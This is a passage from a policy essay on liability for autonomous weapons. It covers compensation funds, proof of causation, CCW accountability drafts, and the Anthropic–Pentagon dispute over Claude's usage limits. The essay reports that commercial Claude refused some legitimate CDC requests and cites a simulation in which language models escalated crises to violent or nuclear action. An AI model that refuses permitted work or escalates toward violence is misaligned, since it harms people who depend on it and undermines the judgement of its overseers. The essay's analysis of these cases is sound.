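A rich state might come to see compensation as a fee for killing civilians. If destroying a radar is worth tens of millions of dollars to an air force, an expected bill of $240,000 will rarely stop the mission. According to Abraham, even Crootof doubts that liability would directly make states more careful. Abraham's own research on armed forces supports that doubt, though he finds that liability can affect their conduct in other ways.

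But states usually pay nothing today when a killing is lawful, so requiring payment could hardly encourage more such killings. The danger is that payment replaces other consequences. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that punishing a perpetrator gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, which compensation does not. A scheme should therefore leave prosecutors free to act after the state has paid. It should also require the state to publish an explanation of each strike, because a ministry that has repeatedly paid for the same software fault will find it hard to call the next case an accident. Donilon and colleagues likewise see compensation as a way to make the harm to civilians visible.

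### Persuading states to agree

Crootof thinks governments object more to being blamed than to paying. She cites the American offer of compensation after Flight 655, and the roughly $32 million the United States paid to civilian victims and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. A separate name for wrongs that are not crimes might let states pay without humiliation.

These precedents are weaker than they look, because a government can stop voluntary payments whenever it likes. Smart's *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* describes the American compensation scheme as the most extensive available to civilian victims. But the scheme has a "combat exclusion", so it is better suited to a farmer whose wall was knocked down by an army lorry than to the family of someone killed in an air strike. Governments have also negotiated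 more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

Crootof warns that if states reject liability, public anger after a disaster could push courts to stretch criminal law to cover accidents, which may be worse for those states than liability. There is little sign of this so far. No prosecution has followed the deaths of more than 150 people at Minab.

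A legislature could adopt a national scheme without waiting for Russia or any other state to consent, although a later legislature could repeal it. Donilon and colleagues propose one based on an American programme from the Second World War, which provides compensation when civilian contractors are injured or killed by the hazards of war. Under their plan, a state would make similar payments to any civilian harmed by its military operations.

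### Proving whose weapon did it

Under strict liability, the families don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that this state's weapon hit the bus. That is hard when two armies fly similar drones over the same town. A state might also claim that the enemy had hacked its munition. Crootof would hold the state that owns a weapon liable even if it was hacked, which would give states a reason to secure their weapons.

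The ICJ faced similar problems of proof when it ordered Uganda in 2022 to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million for its part in a war there. Normally the claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the violation and the injury. Abraham describes how the court relaxed this requirement by making Uganda disprove its responsibility for injuries in territory it had occupied, and by awarding overall sums for mass harm without calculating each loss. Several judges criticised the result, and one described the sums as "snatched from thin air".

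Autonomous weapons offer a better reason to shift the burden of proof, because the state that launched the munition holds the engagement record. If the families produced wreckage of a type the state uses and evidence that the state was attacking the area that day, the state would have to release its record or lose the case. It could still win by showing that its munition struck somewhere else. This rule would give armies a financial reason to keep good records, which the glass-box scheme also requires.

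### The accountability paragraphs of September 2026

The CCW's expert group has aimed much lower. The elements in its September 2026 report include measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told the United Nations meeting a week after the group adopted them. None of the five paragraphs on this subject in the draft that went into the final week mentioned compensation:

- States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because responsibility cannot pass to machines.
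- States must ensure that individuals are accountable, including through a responsible chain of command.
- States should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training.
- States must take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL.

The last of these comes closest to enforcement, and the chair had narrowed it so that each state would deal only with its own use of the weapons. Some delegations still objected, according to the United Nations transcript for 2 September. Russia called it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and wanted it deleted. The United States considered such mechanisms good practice rather than a legal duty, and asked for "should" in place of "must". Turkey offered to accept "appropriate" mechanisms instead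 of "effective" ones.

Pakistan replied that the key word was "internal". The paragraph prescribed no institution or procedure, and customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. This answers Russia's complaint, but it means the paragraph adds little. Turkey also proposed a clause providing that the elements do not create, alter or expand any state's obligations. Under that clause, the choice of verb would matter little, because even "must" would impose no new obligation.

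A bigger weakness is that only a possible violation triggers an investigation. A ministry that regards the strike on the bus as an innocent malfunction could decide that there was no possible violation and so no need to investigate. An exact rule would require an investigation after any civilian death, or any engagement outside the limits the commander had set. The ministry would then have to investigate before deciding whether the strike was lawful.

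### Inquiry by outsiders

An international body for such inquiries already exists. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I provides for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which has fifteen independent members and can examine alleged serious violations of IHL. States set it up in 1991, but it did not begin its first investigation until 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic on an international monitoring patrol.

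The commission can rarely act without the consent of the states involved. More than seventy states have accepted its authority in advance, but the United States has not, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. When Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry into the American attack on its hospital in Kunduz, the commission offered its services, but the United States and Afghanistan did not accept. The commission may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict request it.

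Willing states could still use the commission at little cost. They could agree in advance to let it investigate any civilian deaths their autonomous weapons cause, and to publish what it finds. They would not need to create a new organisation, though the commission would have to hire people who can read engagement records.

A treaty body with its own power of inquiry would be much stronger. It could open a case when any member asked, demand the engagement record within thirty days and draw an adverse conclusion if the state refused. The chemical weapons inspectors' findings on Syria show that an international body can identify an attacker over the objections of the attacker's powerful ally. But the body would have these powers only over states that joined the treaty.

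### A compensation fund

An inquiry may take years, and injured people need money sooner. States could pay into a common fund that compensates victims who show that an autonomous weapon probably caused their injury, even before anyone has established whose weapon it was. If such weapons killed 400 civilians a year and the fund paid $250,000 for each death, it would need $100 million a year. Spread over two million registered drones, that would be $50 per drone a year.

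A flat charge would be unfair to careful states, which would subsidise careless ones. The fund could raise the charge for states with many proven incidents, as car insurers do, and recover money from a state once investigators had identified it as responsible. A state could keep its charge low by hiding incidents, so they would still need to be investigated.

States have paid war victims on a far larger scale. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants and took the money from Iraq's oil revenues. This was possible because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council agreed on the scheme. Crootof (2023) notes in *Implementing War Torts* that such one-off bodies, including the claims commission proposed for Ukraine, help specific and politically popular groups. A permanent fund could also help people whose suffering attracts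 less attention.

### Suppliers and sanctions

States that sell autonomous weapons have influence over states that refuse inspections. A supplier often provides spare parts and software updates, so it can demand incident reports after the sale and stop its support if the buyer hides them. It may also hold the test results that families need to prove a known fault.

Under existing law, a state shares responsibility if it knowingly helps another violate international law, and the Arms Trade Treaty forbids its members to export weapons they know the buyer would use for war crimes. But knowledge is hard to prove, and the United States and Russia are not members of the treaty. In the Geneva talks, Turkey wanted to delete a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The American delegation insisted that states have no duty to prevent violations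 by other states.

National courts can sometimes enforce export rules. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations in Gaza. The Dutch supreme court later set the order aside but told the government to reassess the exports. A similar case about a munition would be stronger if the supplier had to collect incident reports, because the government could not then claim it knew nothing.

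Sanctions can put pressure on states that no court can reach, but they work slowly. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned Iranian makers of the attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine, but Russia learned to build the drones in its own factories. Russia and the United States can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Governments that act outside the council tend to punish rivals and spare allies. An independent finding would make it harder to explain why one state faces sanctions for a strike and another does not, but it would not stop governments from favoring their allies.

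## What can be asked of developers

A state that exports munitions can demand incident reports from its buyers, but the company that built the weapon may know more about its faults than either government. The duties the law can fairly impose on that company depend on what the company knew and could have prevented.

If a weapons manufacturer made the munition that hit the bus, its engineers chose the pictures used to train the recognition program, ran the trials in which the munition mistook one bus in fifty for a radar truck, and decided whether to fit a stop command. Now suppose instead that a software contractor built a targeting program around a general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude. The model's supplier trained it to write, program and answer questions for all kinds of customers. The supplier may never have tested whether the model can tell a bus from a radar truck, and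 may not know what data the contractor feeds into it.

| Company | What it usually knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a whole weapon | Error rates in trials, design faults, safe conditions of use | Correct the software, add a stop command, refuse to deliver |
| Contractor that builds a model into a military system | How the model's output reaches the operator | Display warnings, require a human decision on each target |
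| Supplier of a general-purpose model | General weaknesses, such as a tendency to invent facts | Refuse to sell, limit use by contract, train the model to refuse |

People earlier in the development process know even less about how their work will be used. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that AI researchers often don't know that their work may shape combat. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of its control over how the model is used. Chinese researchers built ChatBIT, a military tool, on Meta's Llama model, although Llama's licence forbade military use.

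### Two shields in American law

People injured by a defective car can sue its maker, but American law protects the makers of military equipment from many such claims. The main precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

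1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a design means trading safety against combat performance, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice. If an air force approved a munition without a stop command, the maker would therefore have a strong defence. The defence is less clear for a recognition program, because the air force may specify that it must find 95% of radars, but nobody specifies the millions of numbers in the network that make it confuse buses with trucks. If officials saw the figure of one in fifty and bought the munition anyway, the maker could still argue that the air force approved the fault.

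The defence is poorly suited to general-purpose models because the government usually buys them finished and specifies little of their design. Some American courts have refused to apply *Boyle* to goods bought off the shelf. The third condition usefully rewards companies for disclosing faults, but it covers only dangers they know about, so a company that never tests its software on buses can meet it without disclosing the faults those tests would have found.

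The second shield is the bar on combat claims, which defeated the Iran Air Flight 655 families' suit against the makers of the ship's combat system. The Supreme Court narrowed it in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor*. A suicide bomber who worked on an American base in Afghanistan had wounded a soldier. The court let the soldier sue the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. By that reasoning, a company that hid a known fault might have to face trial, but one that delivered what the air force ordered probably would not. The bus passengers' families would also need evidence, which the government might withhold as a state secret.

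### Complicity in a later crime

Prosecutors could in theory charge an engineer or executive with helping to commit a war crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which hardly any developer does. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard, requiring only that the helper knew the assistance would contribute to the crime and that the assistance had a substantial effect on it.

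In 2005, a court in the Netherlands convicted the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of an ingredient for mustard gas in the 1980s. His case shows what a successful prosecution needs. Iraq was already at war when he made the sales, and the judges found that he knew what the chemical was for.

An engineer who finished a recognition program three years before the strike on the bus knew nothing about the war, the captain or the town. War crimes must also be connected to an armed conflict, and lawyers disagree about how far programming done in peacetime can meet this requirement. Even if a court accepted the connection, the engineer could not be an accomplice, because the captain's honest mistake was not a crime. But if the engineer had secretly programmed the munition to target buses, the engineer could be guilty as the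 main perpetrator, with the captain as an unwitting tool.

Continuing support carries more legal risk for a company than work it has already completed. If an army deliberately uses a munition against civilians and the maker learns of it, every software update the maker supplies afterwards is assistance given with knowledge of the crimes, much like van Anraat's later deliveries.

### The European Union's exclusion

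The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators explained that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. However, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so the exclusion leaves a gap in the regulation of military AI.

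The EU AI Act excludes AI systems only if they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to armies and to traffic authorities, the civilian version must still comply. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have also had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. This documentation may help a military contractor, but the act does not require it to cover targeting.

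### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Little law is aimed at developers, so contracts have become the main way for a model's supplier to limit military use. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far such limits can go. The fullest account of it is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

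American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

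That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, saying that selling Claude without these limits would contradict the company's purpose.

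On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

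The Pentagon's stated aims were close to Anthropic's. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. But it would not let a supplier write those aims into a contract, and Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He also gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude. The war with Iran began the following morning.

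Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. In the memorandum, Michael listed the restrictions, Anthropic's statements to the press and its ability to change the model, and wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

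### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
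| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Main cause of the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Owed before the designation | Notice afterwards was enough |

Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which was aimed at covert sabotage. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but offered no evidence that it could. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin replied that many software vendors could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in its public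 disagreement. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company.

The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions". But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. On this reading, "manipulate" can simply mean to control and "deny" can mean to refuse, so limits that a developer openly declares can count as a security risk.

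Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that backed Anthropic in the case, argues that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

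Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the wording differs, but they also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, since he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the term. The Pentagon's history with Anthropic supports Lin, because the same limits had troubled nobody for two years and Michael wrote that the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. Both motives probably played a part. The ban on all business with contractors is the hardest measure to explain except as punishment.

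On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court decides.

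The ruling fits awkwardly with *Boyle*, which protects a contractor from lawsuits if it tells the government that its product is unsafe for some purpose. Under the ruling, the Pentagon may be able to exclude the same contractor as a security risk if it writes that warning into the contract as a forbidden use.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not to have them independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's, because the main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgement. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the policies in force when the two sides signed it, so weakening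 the directive later would not change the contract's limits.

OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. Running only in the cloud would keep the models off munitions that have to work without a radio link, but it would not prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a drone with a radio link. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

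xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly did much the same in April 2026. Under the reported terms of Google's contract, the model should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Because several suppliers are willing to accept such terms, one company's refusal delays the Pentagon and perhaps leaves it with a somewhat worse model, but does not determine what the Pentagon can do.

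### Whether a supplier would notice a breach

Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon respected the company's limits on the use of Claude. Lin found that these limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technologically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If a unit let Claude pick targets for a drone, Anthropic would probably find out only from a contractor, a leak or the press.

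Developers can also take a risk by asking how their models were used. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

Even full access to the prompts might not show whether the military had breached the contract. "Rank these forty vehicles by military value" is an ordinary request if an officer then examines each vehicle, but part of an autonomous attack if another program sends the list straight to drones. An inspector would need the engagement record as well as the prompt. The Pentagon's inspector general, who already has access to secret material, could compare the two and tell the supplier only whether the military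 had kept to the contract.

A supplier can instead train the model to refuse certain requests, which works even without outside monitoring. But the model cannot detect whether a person will review its answer, and it may refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A similar refusal during an air attack could lead to deaths. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail.

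### Who should set the limits

The best argument for limits set by developers is that a developer knows how its model fails. A ladder manufacturer can warn that its ladder is unsafe near power lines without claiming authority over the electricity grid. Amodei's emails about reliability were mostly this kind of warning. Developers' limits also matter more when public ones are missing. No American statute generally requires a human to approve each lethal attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

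But Anthropic's objection to surveillance was partly a political judgement, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces uncertainty in operations when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Joel Thayer works for a think tank close to the Trump administration and filed a brief for the government, but his concern is reasonable. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to support a Ukrainian drone attack near Crimea. People who admire Anthropic's limits may like those set by another company much less.

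A company should therefore have more power before a sale than during an operation. Before a sale, it can state what the product cannot safely do and refuse terms it dislikes, and the government can buy elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals court. Thayer likewise accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. During an operation, the company should not be able to switch off a system or decide case by case whether an attack may proceed, because a commander with two minutes to stop a missile has no time to ask for an exception.

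Punishing a company for refusing a contract term is different from buying from another supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. If refusing a term can lead to losses that large, other suppliers will hesitate to tell the Pentagon that their models are unsuitable for a weapon, and commanders will lose a useful source of warnings.

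### Proposals for developers in late 2026

Most current proposals would replace private promises with duties that apply to every company.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | An examiner tests the finished system before use | Few agreed tests exist for AI | No binding international standard |
| Logs and incident reports | Faults reach the maker and other users | The maker may never hear of an incident | Duties on weapons and the Pentagon in two Senate proposals |
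| Documentation of known limits | Buyers learn where the software fails | A company may avoid testing | Required for civilian models in the EU |
| Protected whistleblowing | Staff can report hidden faults or breaches | Much of the evidence is classified | US law protects many contractors' staff |
| Export conditions | The seller can require reports and stop updates | Foreign users can reach a cloud model without a shipment | Licences cover weapons more clearly than general-purpose models |
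| Statutory limits on use | One rule for every supplier | The Pentagon would still hold the evidence | Bills in the US Senate |

*Certification* would have to apply to the whole military system, because the same model can draft letters in one program and rank targets in another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and helps to decide or advises on lethal force, even if a person supervises it. This would include decision-support software. They warn that current certification was designed for conventional equipment. For example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may have an unnoticed weakness that makes it fail in the tropics.

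Suppliers of general-purpose models could document more about how their models behave in war. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A simulation is a poor guide to what a model would do inside a supervised military program, but a contractor should know about such results before building such a program. The buyer could then run the same test on the finished system.

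*Incident reporting* needs to be required of the armed forces as well as the company. American makers of medical devices have 30 days to report a death after learning that their device may have caused it. This works because hospitals must report such deaths too. A munitions maker may never learn of an incident unless the armed forces report it. If Congress adopts the Senate committee's plan for failure reports, it could also require the Pentagon to pass the technical details to the manufacturer.

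Employees may be the only people outside the military who know that a company has hidden a fault. American law protects contractors' employees who report a serious danger or a violation of law to Congress or an inspector general. This protection does not cover work for the intelligence agencies, and someone who gives classified evidence to a journalist risks prison. A rule that names an official with security clearance to receive reports about AI weapons would help more than a general promise of protection.

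Limits set by law would answer the main objection to Anthropic's position, because elected legislators would choose them and the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing supplier. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These are nearly the same two limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. Neither this bill nor Adam Schiff's June bill is known to have become law, and each will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.
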